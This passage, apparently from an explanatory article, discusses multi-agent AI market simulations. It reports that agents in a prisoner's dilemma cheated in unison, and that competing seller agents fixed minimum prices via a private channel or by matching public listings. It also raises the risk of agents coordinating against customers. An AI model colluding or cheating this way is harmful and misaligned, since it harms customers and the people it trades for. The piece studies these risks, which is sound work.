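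A market in which every trader runs the same model may also be unusually fragile. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the AI agents all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same moment. In another test, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched each other's prices through the public listings. AI agents that coordinate well enough to boycott a cheat may also coordinate against their customers.

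The simulations are more useful for finding rules that fail even in a simple market. Ng and Shen's sanctions failed even though the agents could see who had cheated, and a real market would add disputes about quality and traders who can change their names. The simulations also suggest that rules that block cheating are more reliable than threats, because they work regardless of the agent's goals. This applies only to conditions a rule can define exactly, such as whether both sides delivered.

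The largest gap in these experiments is that the agents did not act for anyone who had something to lose. Nobody in CoordX World could rewrite Anchor's prompt after its 54 punishments. None of the experiments tested whether a company whose AI agent kept costing it money would change the prompt, switch to another model or shut the agent down.
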